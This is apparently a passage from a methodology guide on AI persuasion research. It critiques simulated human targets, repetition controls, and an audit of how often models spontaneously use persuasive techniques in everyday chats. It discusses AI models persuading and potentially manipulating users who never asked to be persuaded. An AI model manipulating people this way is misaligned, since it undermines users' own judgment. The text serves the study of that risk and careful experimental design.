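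A second useful control repeats the claim without arguing for it. This separates the effect of insistence from the effect of argument, and it has already revealed a problem with simulated people.

### Simulated people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the person. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, which also reports experiments on people, compares three kinds of simulated target. One is a language model instructed to act as the person being persuaded. Another also receives an outline of how the person's beliefs relate to each other.

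The third is a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with a probability for each. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention might support the belief that social media make people stupid. At each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into arguments, and each argument raises or lowers the probabilities of the beliefs it concerns. A language model then writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

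The researchers tested the simulated targets with GPT-5 as the persuader and with a crude program that only repeated either that the claim was true or that it was false. They also checked whether a target's belief moved as far when the persuader argued for a claim as when it argued against it. The last two columns below are in points on a 0–100 belief scale.

| Target | How human it seemed (0–100) | Extra movement from bare repetition | Gap between arguing for and against |
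|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | −6.9 | 7.7 |
| Language model | 64.7 | +7.6 | 15.4 |
| Language model with outline | 64.2 | +9.8 | 23.6 |

Both language-model targets moved more when the persuader only repeated the claim than when GPT-5 gave reasons. In one conversation, repetition moved a target by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one. When the researchers ranked six persuaders, the program that repeated the claim came first with one language-model target and second with the other, ahead of several of the strongest models then available, but it came last with the Bayesian network.

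The people in the study talked only to GPT-5, so the study did not measure how bare repetition affects people. People would probably not find it more convincing than an argument. A team that tested manipulative messages on a language model without a repetition control could easily credit the manipulation for an effect that any insistent message would have had.

The last column points to a possible problem with mirror-image controls. If a simulated target moves toward a claim much more easily than away from it, equally strong arguments for and against the claim will appear to have different effects.

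The evidence that the Bayesian network resembles people is weaker than it looks from the score. The judge was another language model, GPT-5.4, which read 50 conversations of each kind. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* also reports a test that started each simulator with a real person's beliefs and compared its final beliefs with those of another person with similar initial beliefs. The three simulators had average errors of 14.3 to 14.5 points, so the test hardly distinguishes them. Predicting one person's beliefs from another's gave an error of 15.1 points. The simulators' smaller errors don't mean they were more human than people, because a guess near the middle of a group is usually closer to any one member than another random member is.

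### Prompts for an audit of everyday conversations

Simulated users can also show how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) generated 6,000 conversations from 40 Reddit questions, using five models and 15 styles of simulated user, such as argumentative or emotional. They ran each combination twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt to be persuasive. They call the persuasive version the control, whereas in most persuasion experiments the control is the version without persuasion.

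Another language model then labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies. It identified at least one technique in all but three of the 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same questions. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which includes explaining something step by step, so most of these replies were probably not manipulative. A long reply also has more room for a technique than a short comment. When the researchers checked the labels against those of two experts, only about 58% of the techniques identified by the labelling model matched the experts' labels.

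The comparison between the two prompts is harder to interpret, because they differ in several ways.

| | Ordinary prompt | Persuasive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role | None | Expert in simplifying complex information |
| Task | Write the next reply an AI would make | Reply persuasively to the user's latest message |
| Style | No instructions | Attend to language, tone, structure and clarity |
| Goal | None | Convince the user that the answer is correct |

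With the persuasive prompt, the models used logical appeals in 77.4% of replies, up from 68.9%. Presenting facts in a particular light ("framing" in the study) became 18.4 percentage points more common, and questions encouraging the user to reflect became 17.6 points less common. Some of these changes may come from the instruction to persuade, but an expert who has to simplify something would also explain more and ask fewer questions.

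A better-matched ordinary prompt would keep the expert role and the style advice, but replace "persuasive" with "informative" and change the goal from convincing the user to helping the user understand the answer. The two prompts would then be almost the same length and differ mainly in their aim.

The number of turns could differ too. Before each message, the simulated user decided whether it had the information it wanted, and the conversation ended if it did. A confident answer might therefore end a conversation after one reply, while a reflective question might keep it going. The two sets of replies could then come from different stages of a conversation. Comparing only the first replies, which every conversation has, would avoid this.

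### Length and simulated people

A simulator that reacts to arguments as people do may still react quite differently to length. A person who faces 300 words may skim them, get tired or be impressed by the effort. The Bayesian network has no attention that could lapse, so length affects it mainly through the number of arguments the first step extracts. Padding may therefore have no effect, while ten arguments update the network ten times, even though a person might remember only two of them.

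A language-model target also processes the whole message, but the experiments with neutral exchanges show that a longer conversation can change its answers for reasons unrelated to persuasion. It doesn't experience a wait, so a delay between messages, like the one in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, would not affect it.

Simulated people also leave conversations for different reasons than real people do. In the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues, they left when they had their answer. Real people also leave because they are bored, annoyed or interrupted, and a longer message makes some of these more likely.

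Researchers can still use simulators to find faults in a control conversation, such as a neutral assistant that keeps recommending one product. Before using simulators to decide how closely message lengths must match, they should test the same short and long messages on a sample of people and on the simulator. If long messages move people 4 points more than short ones but move the simulator 12 points more, a length difference that looks serious in simulation may matter much less in an experiment with people.
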